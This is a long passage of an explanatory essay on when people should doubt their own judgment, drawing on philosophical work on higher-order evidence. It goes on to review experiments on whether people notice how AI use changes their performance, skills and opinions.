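How far should Aisha's confidence fall? Under a simple rule formulated by the philosopher Roger White, her confidence in a conclusion should equal the reliability she would have expected of herself beforehand, which is 50%. This leaves out how likely the conclusion was before she did any calculations. If she is equally reliable whichever answer is correct, then

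confidence in the conclusion = *p* × *r* / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*))

where *p* is her confidence before calculating and *r* is the chance that her calculation gives the right answer.

| Confidence before calculating | If she is right 50% of the time | If she is right 80% of the time | If she is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
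| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.7% |

If her calculation is no better than a coin toss, she should be as confident as she was before making it. If she had filled the tank generously and was already 80% sure of having enough fuel, she should go back to 80%, not 50%. Similarly, an editor who learns that her judgment of opening paragraphs has become worthless should rely on what she would expect before reading one, for example that this author's openings usually work.

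### Why Aisha cannot clear herself

Christensen and Elga rely on an independence principle. Roughly, when someone has a reason to doubt a piece of her reasoning, she should not use that same reasoning to judge how reliable it is. Under this principle, Aisha, who is at risk of hypoxia, cannot argue that her reasoning must be fine because her gauges show that she has enough fuel and that is the answer she reached.

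Another of Christensen's examples shows how much the principle matters. A man correctly solves a simple logic puzzle, then learns that his coffee contained a drug. It leaves people feeling normal, but 80% of them are susceptible and almost always get such puzzles wrong. Suppose that susceptible people get 2% right and immune people get them all right. If he could take it for granted that his answer was correct, the chance that he was immune would rise from 20% to about 93%. But susceptible people could use the same argument to convince themselves that they were immune. If he leaves his solution out of it, the chance that he answered correctly is only about 22%. (Christensen found that opinions on this case varied widely. Some people thought the man should be no more than 20% confident, and others that he should stay fully confident.)

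The main difficulty with the principle is that following it means setting aside good evidence. The man's answer follows logically from the puzzle, as he correctly sees, and nothing he learns about his coffee can change that. Christensen, in *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, accepts that the requirements of rationality can conflict. Suppose a pilot is 95% sure that two statements are both true, and has correctly worked out that together they imply a third. By the laws of probability, she should be at least 95% sure of the third. But if she then learns that hypoxia has probably impaired her logic, she should be less than 95% sure of it. Christensen thinks it is better for her to lower her confidence, but that her beliefs will be imperfect whatever she does.

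Thomas Kelly objects that the principle makes rationality too easy. Under it, someone could reason very badly, lower her confidence on learning that she was tired, and end up as rational as someone who made no mistake. Christensen replies that she has responded correctly to only part of her evidence, so the person who did every step properly is still more rational.

The principle would also lead to near-total doubt if it required people to distrust every faculty they couldn't independently show to be reliable. Katia Vavova and Christensen avoid this by requiring doubt only when someone has a good independent reason to think she is mistaken. On their version, the editor has to distrust her judgment only if she has some sign that it has become worse, not just because a year has passed.

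### Standing firm

Defenders of the "steadfast" view think that Aisha should stay confident that she has enough fuel and that her evidence shows it. Their best argument is that her evidence does show it. Michael Titelbaum argues that a rational person cannot be mistaken about what rationality requires in her situation. On this view, if Aisha doubted what her gauges support, she would be making a mistake, even if an understandable one. If she stood firm, her beliefs about the fuel and about her own reasoning would also fit together, which they may not do on the other views.

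But standing firm looks dogmatic, and pilots could not use the steadfast view as advice. The view does not permit a pilot who has miscalculated to keep her answer, because her evidence does not support that answer, but she can't tell that she has miscalculated. If every pilot at Aisha's altitude tried to follow the view by trusting their own calculations, half of them would act on the wrong answer.

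### Separating the two questions

A third group, called level-splitters, say Aisha should answer each question from the evidence that bears on it. The gauges are evidence that she has enough fuel, so she should believe that she does. The altimeter is evidence that she has reasoned badly, so she should also believe that her evidence may well not support her conclusion about the fuel. The view's main attraction is that she ignores none of her evidence.

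This combination is odd, however. It is an example of epistemic akrasia, which means holding a belief while thinking it is probably irrational. Sophie Horowitz gives the example of Sam, a detective who works late into the night and becomes confident that Lucy stole some jewels. His partner then tells him that he almost always misreads evidence when he works late. It would be strange for Sam to remain sure of Lucy's guilt while believing that his evidence probably doesn't support it. Horowitz also points out that if Aisha could reason like this on flight after flight, she could bootstrap her way to the conclusion that her record was perfect, as Roxanne did with her fuel gauge.

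Even so, akrasia may sometimes be rational. Timothy Williamson's example is an unmarked clock whose single hand jumps from minute to minute. Suppose the hand is at 20, and the most that Chloe's eyesight justifies is 50% confidence in the true position and 25% in each of its neighbours. She therefore gives 50% to minute 20. But if the hand were at 19 or 21, she should have given minute 20 only 25%. Her best estimate of the confidence she ought to have is

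0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 25% = 37.5%

So Chloe is more confident in 20 than she expects she ought to be, although she has responded to her evidence perfectly. Elga explains that this is harmless because she can predict that the most rational opinion will differ from the truth in this case. Sam has no such excuse, since he has every reason to think that following the evidence would lead him towards the thief.

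### Do rules for self-doubt undermine themselves?

Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, supports level-splitting by raising problems for the alternatives. Suppose people should believe what their evidence supports and should also give up beliefs that seem to come from flawed reasoning. These two rules conflict in Aisha's case. Philosophers could add an exception to the first rule for people at risk of hypoxia, but someone could then get evidence that she had misapplied the amended rule. Or they could rank the second rule above the first, but someone could get evidence that this ranking was wrong. She would then need a further rule to deal with that evidence, and so on without end.

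A master rule that covered every situation would avoid conflicts, but it would be too complicated for anyone to follow. It would also have to be immune to doubt, and if one rule can be immune, it is unclear why the simple rule about following one's evidence could not be immune too.

Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can be rational even when the person has what looks like strong evidence that it is not. But she thinks pilots who ignore the altimeter are being unreasonable, because people with that habit will often end up with false beliefs. In practice, her view is therefore closer to Christensen's than it first appears.

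Another objection is that a rule for self-doubt can apply to itself. A philosopher might believe that people should become less confident when equally good thinkers disagree with them, then learn that many such thinkers reject this rule. By her own rule, she should become less confident in it. But if she stops following it, she no longer has that reason to doubt it, so she returns to it and the cycle repeats. Elga answers that the most basic rules must be exempt from their own demands. Christensen answers that a person should keep following a correct rule even while she has reason to doubt it, though he admits that this involves some akrasia.

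These objections are serious for anyone who wants a complete theory of rationality. They are less serious for Aisha, who has reason to doubt her fuel calculation but no special reason to doubt that pilots short of oxygen should be careful. A severe lack of oxygen could impair her caution as well as her arithmetic, so she would be safer following a rule she had adopted on the ground. Miriam Schoenfield similarly distinguishes the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. If someone needs to leave home at 10:30 but always runs late, leaving at 10:30 is the best plan to follow, but she will do better if she plans to leave at 10.

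### Treating one's reasoning as an instrument

In a recent draft, *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, Schoenfield asks whether people can treat their own reasoning as they would a thermometer. The formula above does this by treating Aisha's conclusion as a reading from an instrument of known reliability. If nothing more were involved, the puzzle would disappear, because Aisha could use ordinary probability to discount an unreliable reading without ignoring any evidence.

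Schoenfield argues that this works for eyesight but not for doubts about what one's evidence supports. Suppose that before doing her calculations, Aisha thinks her gauges are equally likely to support having enough fuel and not having enough. The gauges alone should then leave her 50% confident that she has enough, so they don't strongly support either answer until she adds the result of her own reasoning. But she reasoned that the gauges alone do strongly support having enough fuel, which she would now have to regard as false. The method therefore requires inconsistent claims about what the gauges alone support.

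Her tentative solution is to distinguish how confident a person would be if asked for an immediate answer from how confident they would be after careful thought. Before calculating, Aisha has no immediate answer about what her gauges show, but she expects to trust whatever she concludes after thinking it through. Once she learns about the hypoxia, she no longer trusts her careful thinking and returns to having no answer. Her doubt is therefore about how far she can trust her own reflection at the moment, not about what rationality requires.

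Schoenfield offers this as a sketch of what people do when they give up a belief in such circumstances, not as a theory of ideal rationality. The sketch seems accurate. For example, an editor may have no opinion of a page after glancing at it, and rely on a second, slower reading to form one. If she learned that her slow readings had become unreliable, she would have to go back to having no opinion or find another reader.

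### Trusting a future self

Aisha knows what might be wrong with her, but someone whose opinions have changed over a year may not know whether anything is wrong. That person has to decide whether to trust their earlier judgment or their later judgment.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle for people looking ahead. If P0 stands for a person's probabilities today and P1 for her probabilities at some later time, then for any claim A,

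P0(A | P1(A) = *x*) = *x*

The vertical line means "given that". Supposing that tomorrow she will be 90% confident of rain, she should be 90% confident of it now. This is the reflection principle, and it implies that her confidence today should be the average of the levels she might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. If she thinks she is equally likely to be 90% or 30% confident tomorrow, she should be 60% confident today.

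*Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen, 1995) defends a more general version with the example of a weather forecaster. In the evening he announces a 50% chance of rain, but his own procedures guarantee that he will announce less than 20% in the morning, whatever data arrive overnight. Something must be wrong with his evening forecast, since he could already have corrected it.

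The principle seems to fail when people expect their judgment to get worse. Suppose a woman is about to take a drug that will make her 99% sure she can fly. She should not be 99% sure now, even supposing that the drug will work. Forgetting causes the same problem. A man who had a croissant this morning is certain that he did. If he eats one about every tenth day, then in a year he may think it only 10% likely that he had one on this date. It would be absurd for him to lower his confidence to 10% today.

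Van Fraassen replies that in a year the man will do better to have no opinion about any particular morning, which the principle allows. On the drug, he argues that a person who foresees a bad influence should first commit herself to resisting it and to changing her mind only for good reasons. If the influence will be too strong to resist, he says, what she says under it will not be her own considered opinion, any more than what she says in her sleep. This is plausible for a drug that makes people think they can fly. It is less plausible for his milder example of someone who is confident that he can drive home after a large dinner with plenty of wine, because that opinion, though wrong, seems to be his own.

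*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) instead restricts the principle to people who are certain that they will respond properly to true evidence. Few people can be certain of that over a year.

### Trusting a past self

Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, adds a principle for changes that make people's opinions worse. After such a change, a person should defer to her earlier self. In simplified form:

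P1(A | P0(A) = *x*) = *x*

Suppose someone has become confused about the day of a dental appointment, and learns that she used to be sure it was on Tuesday. She should now be sure that it is on Tuesday. If she can't remember what she used to think, she should average over the possibilities. For example, if she is 70% confident that she used to be sure it was Tuesday, and 30% confident that she used to be sure it was Wednesday, she should now be 70% confident that it is Tuesday.

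The forward-looking principle applies to favourable changes, such as learning, and the backward-looking principle applies to unfavourable changes, such as forgetting or getting drunk. Spohn shows that nobody can apply both to the same change, because the person's earlier and later selves would have to defer to each other, which is possible only if they already agree.

A person must therefore decide whether a change was favourable before she knows which principle to use. Spohn leaves this decision to her and says little about how to make it. That is reasonable in a theory about how someone's opinions should fit together, but it does not protect someone whose judgment has worsened but who thinks it has improved. She will apply the forward-looking principle and trust her present judgment over her earlier judgment, and she will still be consistent.

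Spohn argues that every change of belief is either favourable or unfavourable, because beliefs have only one standard, truth. Real changes are often mixed, and he suggests dividing them into steps. An editor might have learned a lot about her readers this year while becoming careless about facts. A pilot with hypoxia may likewise read new information from her gauges while losing her ability to interpret it. She can't defer to her earlier self, who had not seen the gauges, or to her present self, who may have misread them. She would have to work out what she would have concluded with a clear head, a problem Spohn leaves unsolved.

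### When the two selves disagree

Suppose that last year the editor thought readers would follow a certain passage without an explanation, and now she thinks they would be lost. She may have learned how little readers know about the subject, or she may have become a less patient reader who no longer follows the passage herself. Either way, it would feel to her like noticing that the passage is unclear.

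She could treat her earlier self as an adviser who disagrees with her. Elga has proposed that when an adviser disagrees, a person's confidence that she is right should equal what she would have expected in such a disagreement before she thought about the issue. Suppose her earlier self was right about such passages 80% of the time, that the two selves make their mistakes independently, and that either answer was equally likely to begin with. If *E* and *L* are the reliability of the earlier and later self, then when they disagree,

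chance that the later self is right = *L* × (1 − *E*) / (*L* × (1 − *E*) + *E* × (1 − *L*))

| Reliability now (80% last year) | Chance that her present opinion is the right one |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 60% | 27% |

She needs to estimate how reliable she is now, and under the independence principle she can't base that estimate on the disputed passage. Reasoning "I can see now that it's unclear, so I must have improved" would repeat Aisha's bad argument. If she has no other information and thinks she is as likely to have become worse as better, she should give her past and present judgments about equal weight where they disagree.

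A writer who changes her mind about a passage often has other evidence about whether she has learned something. If she changed it because three readers wrote to say they were confused, learning is the more likely explanation, since that reason would also have persuaded her earlier self and she can show the letters to a colleague. If she can say only that the passage strikes her differently now, or if she has been ill or sleeping badly, she has less reason to side with her present opinion. She also needs a record of what she used to think, since her memory of it may have shifted towards her present view.

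### When standards and values change

Sometimes a person's standards of reasoning change, not just how well she applies them. Elga imagines a scholar who tossed a coin to choose between Oxford and Harvard for graduate school. He went to Oxford, where he came to accept a philosophical distinction that he would have rejected at Harvard. In one version, both universities teach the same standards, but students break them out of deference to local experts. The scholar should then become less confident, as Aisha should. In the other version, the universities teach different standards, and students apply them perfectly. Elga argues that the scholar then has no special reason for doubt and may think he was lucky to end up at Oxford.

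This is hard to accept, because a Harvard graduate could think the same about Harvard. Elga grants that the thought is unsettling, but replies that the scholar's only worry is that a consistent set of opinions might still be mistaken, and everyone already has that worry, with or without a coin toss. If he is right, the editor who applies her new standards well does not have to give them up just because she can trace them to a colleague or an AI system. But she can't use them to prove that the change was an improvement.

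With beliefs, at least, there is a fact to measure the standards against, such as whether the plane reaches Hawaii. There may be no comparable fact for values. Spohn thinks that truth is the only measure of a belief, but he says that people can become better or worse in many respects at once and may have no settled preference among the results.

People can lose out from a change in their values even when they foresee it. Van Fraassen describes a boy, Pierino, who thinks a block is worth three marbles, and knows that in a year he will think a marble is worth three blocks. Today he sells three marbles for one block, and next year he buys three marbles back for nine blocks. Each trade seems fair to him when he makes it, but he ends up with the same number of marbles and eight fewer blocks. He could avoid the loss by considering both trades together, but that would not tell him what a marble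 is really worth.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices that change the person who makes them. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way, and some also change what they care about most. Having a first child may do both. Paul also imagines an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted it say that life is now wonderful and that they would never go back, but they are judging by a vampire's tastes. Someone who refuses may be just as content by human standards. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice can base it on whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become, instead of predicting how much they would enjoy it.

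Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) takes a more mathematical approach. He argues that when people make decisions, they should combine the values they have at different times in a weighted average. Suppose the editor could leave editing to run a publishing house. By her present values, staying is worth 8 and moving is worth 4. If she stays, her values will not change. If she moves, she will come to love the work and rate it 9. With a weight of *w* on her future self and 1 − *w* on her present one, staying is worth 8 and moving is worth

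9*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 5*w*

Moving is better only if *w* is more than 0.8, and people could reasonably disagree about how much a future self should count. The average also assumes that a 9 from one self means as much as a 9 from another. That may be false if her standards change, as they did for the patient who lowered his back-pain rating after a kidney stone.

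## Can people tell how AI use affects their performance and skills?

How much the editor should trust her judgment now depends partly on how a year of working with AI has changed it. If a friend asks whether AI has made her a better editor, she might think about the quality of her current work, how much of that quality comes from AI, or her unassisted performance, meaning how well she does a task without AI. She could be right about any one of these and wrong about the others. Most studies so far have tested whether people can judge their work with AI or the benefit they get from it, and few have tested whether people notice a change in what they can do alone.

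Suppose that before she used AI the editor caught 70 of every 100 faults, and that with AI she now catches 85. Her apparent gain combines two things:

apparent gain = benefit of AI + change in unassisted performance

| Faults caught per 100 | If her own skill has fallen | If her own skill has risen |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, a year ago | 70 | 70 |
| Alone, now | 60 | 75 |
| With AI, now | 85 | 85 |
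| Benefit of AI | 25 | 10 |
| Change in unassisted performance | −10 | +5 |
| **Apparent gain** | **15** | **15** |

As long as she always works with AI, she sees the same gain of 15 in both cases. AI helps her more in the case where she has lost skill, so someone who measured only its benefit would see the loss of skill as an improvement.

### Judging work done with AI

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people know how well they have done with AI's help. In the first study, 246 people worked through 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, consulting ChatGPT at least once per problem as required, and then estimated how many they got right. A second study, with 452 people, added a group without AI and promised a small bonus for accurate estimates.

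| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People who used ChatGPT overestimated their scores despite the bonus, but people who worked alone did so by about the same amount. In the second study, the AI group scored 3.6 points higher than the other group and estimated their scores 3.5 points higher, so on average their higher estimates matched their better performance. The first study had suggested that AI users were about twice as biased as other people, but the researchers had to compare them with 3,543 people from an older experiment. The difference did not reappear when they recruited their own comparison group.

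AI users were also no worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, though both groups were poor at it. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, using that person's confidence to guess which was right would succeed about 62% of the time in the AI group and 61% in the group without AI, compared with 50% by chance. In the researchers' statistical model, the Dunning–Kruger effect appeared only among people without AI.

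AI may still change what people base their estimates on. According to HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a press release about the research, most people rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, and often pasted in the problem and accepted the answer. They had little reasoning of their own to assess, and may have relied on their opinion of ChatGPT. People in the first study overestimated ChatGPT, guessing that it would have solved 17.7 of the problems by itself, when it averaged 13.7. If they based their estimates on that opinion, the size and direction of their error would depend on the model. With an AI system that solved nearly all the problems, an estimate of 17 would have been too low.

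In both studies, people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more (correlations of about 0.2). But they were rating their own knowledge, so some of them may just have had a high opinion of themselves in general.

A person who relies on AI also needs to notice when the AI is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly instructed ChatGPT to answer some randomly chosen questions correctly and to give the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short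 explanation either way.

In an experiment by Shaw and Nave, people working alone got 46% of the questions right. Those with access to ChatGPT got 71% right when it was set to be correct and 32% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the questions, and when they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. In a later experiment, they paid participants for correct answers and told them after each question whether they had been right, but wrong advice still lowered accuracy.

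On average, people with access to ChatGPT rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone. Their accuracy, averaged over right and wrong advice, was only about five percentage points higher. People who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident, so their confidence was of little help in noticing the errors they had accepted.

Following AI advice without checking it isn't always careless, as Shaw and Nave acknowledge. Someone who has found ChatGPT reliable has a reason to trust it, and these participants couldn't have known that the researchers had tampered with it. They also rejected wrong answers more often than right ones (20% versus 7%), so some of them were checking.

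### Judging how much AI helped

To judge how much AI helped, people have to estimate how they would have done without it. After working on the law-school problems in the first study, people with ChatGPT guessed that they would have solved 11.6 alone, which implies a benefit of 4.9 points. People in the older experiment, who had no AI, averaged 9.5, so the real benefit was probably closer to 3.5 points. By this rough comparison, people were right that ChatGPT had helped but overestimated how much.

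Software developers have been wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers (METR, 2026). The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether AI was allowed. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown would mean the developers were wrong about the direction.

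These developers were in an unusually good position to judge, because they knew the work well and did some tasks with AI and some without. But no developer did the same task both ways, and tasks vary so much in length that a 19% difference would be hard to notice without averaging over many of them.

People also overestimate how much time AI saves on simple tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 2,691 people and 24 simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming five Olympic medallists. Some people predicted how long the tasks would take, while others did them, either alone or with a chatbot. The predictions averaged 99 seconds alone and 43 with AI, a saving of 56 seconds. The actual times were 94 and 86 seconds, and the 8-second difference was not statistically significant. On the easier half of the tasks, AI made people about 10 seconds slower,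 because they had to write a prompt and read the response.

People predicted almost correctly how long the work would take them alone, but they expected AI-assisted work to take half as long as it did. Those who used AI reported less mental effort, so one possible explanation is that people mistake ease for speed, much as they can mistake easy retrieval for good memory.

Using the chatbot did not correct the error. In another of the three studies, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with or without AI, then gave them two easy tasks and let them choose whether to use it. Those who had just used AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked without it. They were also less inclined to agree that doing the tasks alone would be faster.

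People may also underestimate how often they use AI. One group was asked how they would prefer to do each task and chose AI for 33% of them. A different group did the tasks with a chatbot available and used it for 47%. For the easier tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. Yu and colleagues interpret this gap as people not realizing how much they use AI, but the evidence is indirect. The first group stated a preference, which is not quite a prediction. Someone who would prefer to add two numbers herself may still use a chatbot that is already on the screen, and she may be well aware afterwards that she used it.

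One result suggests people can remember whether they have used AI, at least over a few minutes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, asked people how they had used an AI assistant and checked the answers against the chat logs. Of the 37 people who said they had not used it, about 84% had sent it no messages, and most of the others had sent only one or two. Remembering a year of use would be much harder. If the editor wants to know how much she has relied on AI, she should look at her logs.

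### The disappearing control group

Measuring the benefit of AI requires comparable work done without it, and people who rely on AI may no longer be willing to do that work. METR ran into this problem in a second trial, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Change in time taken when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
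|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The newer results suggest a speedup, though both intervals include zero. METR thinks the results probably understate the real benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

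A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a group of developers has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to 60 of them and cuts the other 40 to two hours each. With AI, all 100 tasks take 680 hours instead of 1,000, a saving of 32%. Now suppose the developers keep 30 of those 40 tasks out of the trial because they don't want to do them by hand. The remaining 70 tasks take 620 hours with AI and 700 without, so the measured saving is only 11%. Randomly assigning the 70 tasks doesn't correct this, because the other 30 were never in the trial.

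The trial had other problems besides developers' reluctance to work without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also put some people off. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they were not allowed to use AI, and those running several AI agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken. METR concluded that developers were probably getting more of a speedup in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it called the trial's data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. It based its conclusion largely on conversations with developers, although its earlier research had shown that developers' impressions could be badly wrong.

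One person can also lose her point of comparison. In her first month with AI, the editor could still remember editing chapters alone. After a year, she has no recent chapter edited without AI to compare, and her memory of the old ones may have shifted to fit what she believes AI does for her. Her work may also have changed, if she now takes on manuscripts she would once have turned down.

Reliance on AI also makes it hard to tell a benefit from a loss of skill. One developer in the second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. This might mean only that working without AI had become tedious. But if the developer had also become slower at writing code unaided, tasks without AI would take longer, and a trial like METR's would show a larger benefit from AI, like the benefit of 25 in the table about the editor. To separate the benefit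 from the loss of skill, researchers would need to know how quickly the developer worked before starting to use AI.

Researchers can use surveys when experiments become difficult. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, how much AI had changed the value of their work. It asked in three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value as without AI. The median answer for speed was 3 times as fast. The difference makes sense, because AI can make people much faster at things that matter little. For example, a researcher might spend an hour using AI to build an interactive display of her data that she would not otherwise have bothered to make.

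Several facts suggest that these answers are too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more of the questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, though AI may also help less with their work. The sample was also unlikely to be typical, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

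When the survey asked about the past, the median respondent thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during METR's first trial, which found a slowdown. The results don't strictly conflict, because the trial studied different people and measured speed rather than value. But by 2026 the survey's respondents believed that AI was doubling the value of their work, and if they judged the past by the present, they could easily have remembered a benefit that wasn't there.

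### Changes in unassisted performance

Researchers test whether AI use affects what people can do alone by letting some people practise with AI and then taking it away. Liu and colleagues did this in three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with an AI assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems unaided. The second experiment repeated this with some improvements, and the third used reading comprehension.

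| Experiment | People analysed | Correct unaided, after using AI | Correct unaided, with no AI earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The first result probably exaggerates the effect. The experiment excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but anyone with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment avoided this by testing everyone unaided at the start, and the gap shrank to six percentage points. People who had used AI also skipped more problems in all three experiments, though in the second the difference was not statistically significant.

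How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked it for answers, and these people later solved 65% of the problems unaided. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as those who never had AI. The groups had started with similar scores, but people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may also have been less willing to make an effort later.

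These experiments show a difference in unassisted performance after 10 to 15 minutes, not a lasting loss of skill. Participants who worked alone had just practised on a dozen similar problems and saw the solution whenever they made a mistake, so part of the gap may come from their improvement rather than a decline in the AI group. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and do not know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

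The main text of the paper does not mention asking participants whether they noticed the effects of using AI. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI use could make self-assessment worse, because people who never struggle with a problem alone don't find out what they are capable of. They also suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone comes to feel slower and harder. This change in standards could lead people to underestimate their skills. For example, an editor who finds a chapter exhausting to edit without AI might conclude that her skills have faded when only her expectations have changed.

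Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) had high-school students practise mathematics with or without GPT-4. One version of the AI tool gave students the answer, while another gave hints as a tutor would. Students whose version gave answers did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in the exam than students who never had the tool, according to figures reported by Fernandes and colleagues. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes a significant mismatch between how much the students thought they had learned and how they performed. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, published by the researchers' own university, even high-achieving students who used AI were too optimistic about their learning.

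This is the most direct evidence that people can fail to notice a harm from using AI, but nobody could have noticed this harm from her own performance alone. For example, a student who would have scored 50 before the lessons might score 58 in the exam, while similar classmates who practised without AI go from 50 to 70. Her score would be 17% lower than theirs. She would be right that she had learned something, and she could discover that she had learned less than they did only by comparing herself with them. Someone whose own score had fallen from 70 to 58 could at least remember doing better.

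A more recent trial found neither a clear loss of skill nor overconfidence. In August 2026, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues had 704 people in Britain practise ten fraction problems, predict how many of six test problems they would solve alone, and then take the test (*Designing Against Deskilling*, 2026). People who practised with an ordinary AI assistant got 62% right, and those who practised without one got 65%, a difference that was not statistically significant. All the groups underestimated their scores on average, and the size of the error did not differ significantly between them.

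This counts against the idea that practising with AI generally makes people overconfident about what they can do alone. It does not show that they would notice a loss, because there may not have been one, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial drop. Unlike the assistant in Liu's experiments, this one explained how to approach a problem by default and gave the complete answer only if someone asked. Fewer than 40% of the people using the ordinary version ever asked for a complete answer. Across all the groups with AI, those who did so more often tended to do worse on the test, but again they had chosen to ask, so asking may not have caused the lower scores.

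The direction of people's errors also seems to depend on the task and on how researchers ask. People in Maier's trial underestimated how they would score on fraction problems they were about to do alone, while people in Fernandes's studies overestimated how well they had done on difficult logic questions. Both errors occurred whether or not people had used AI, so a study that finds overconfidence among AI users needs a comparison group before researchers can attribute it to AI.

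Nearly all this evidence comes from people practising a school subject, often for less than an hour. The editor was already skilled when she began using AI, so her case is closer to that of the experienced doctors in a study Maier and colleagues cite. The doctors used AI for months while examining patients' bowels for growths called adenomas, and afterwards they found fewer adenomas when working without it. The study was observational, so something else may have changed over those months. To learn whether experienced people notice such a change, researchers would have to test them without AI before and after a period of using it, follow similar people who did not use AI, and ask everyone how they thought their unaided work had changed. None of the experiments described here did all of this.

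People may be able to limit the harm without becoming better judges of themselves. In Maier's trial, some participants received a short message after each practice problem describing how much of the work they had left to the assistant and what this meant for their practice. They asked for fewer complete answers and did somewhat better on the later test than people who had AI without the messages, although the evidence for the improvement was fairly weak. Their predictions of their own scores were not significantly more accurate.

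## Do people notice when AI changes their opinions?

An AI system that comments on manuscripts could change the editor's opinions as well as her skill. After a year of using it, she might have less patience with digressions and believe she had come to this view by herself. To find out how often people are wrong about such influence, researchers have to measure it without relying on what people say, and separately ask them whether they were influenced.

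Some researchers record a person's opinion just before and just after she sees what the AI wrote. Others randomly assign people to work with AI or without it and compare the groups' opinions afterwards. A comparison of groups shows that the AI caused a difference, but not whose opinion it changed, and this limits what researchers can conclude about awareness. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people who write an essay alone end up in favour of a policy, compared with 600 of 1,000 who write with an AI system that favours it. The AI must have changed the minds of at least 100 people. If 900 of the 1,000 AI users say that it did not affect them, all 900 could be right. If 950 say so, at least 50 are wrong. In general:

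people who wrongly deny being influenced ≥ people influenced − people who say they were influenced

So even when most people deny that AI influenced them, many of the denials may be true.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that these people were twice as likely as those without AI to write a paragraph supporting the assistant's side. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they agreed with that side.

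In two experiments first described in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 2,582 people write about issues such as the death penalty while an AI system offered biased suggestions for completing their sentences. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, participants' attitudes moved about half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, even when they did not accept its text. The shift among those who did not accept the text is more striking because people who disagreed with the suggestions were probably more likely to ignore them.

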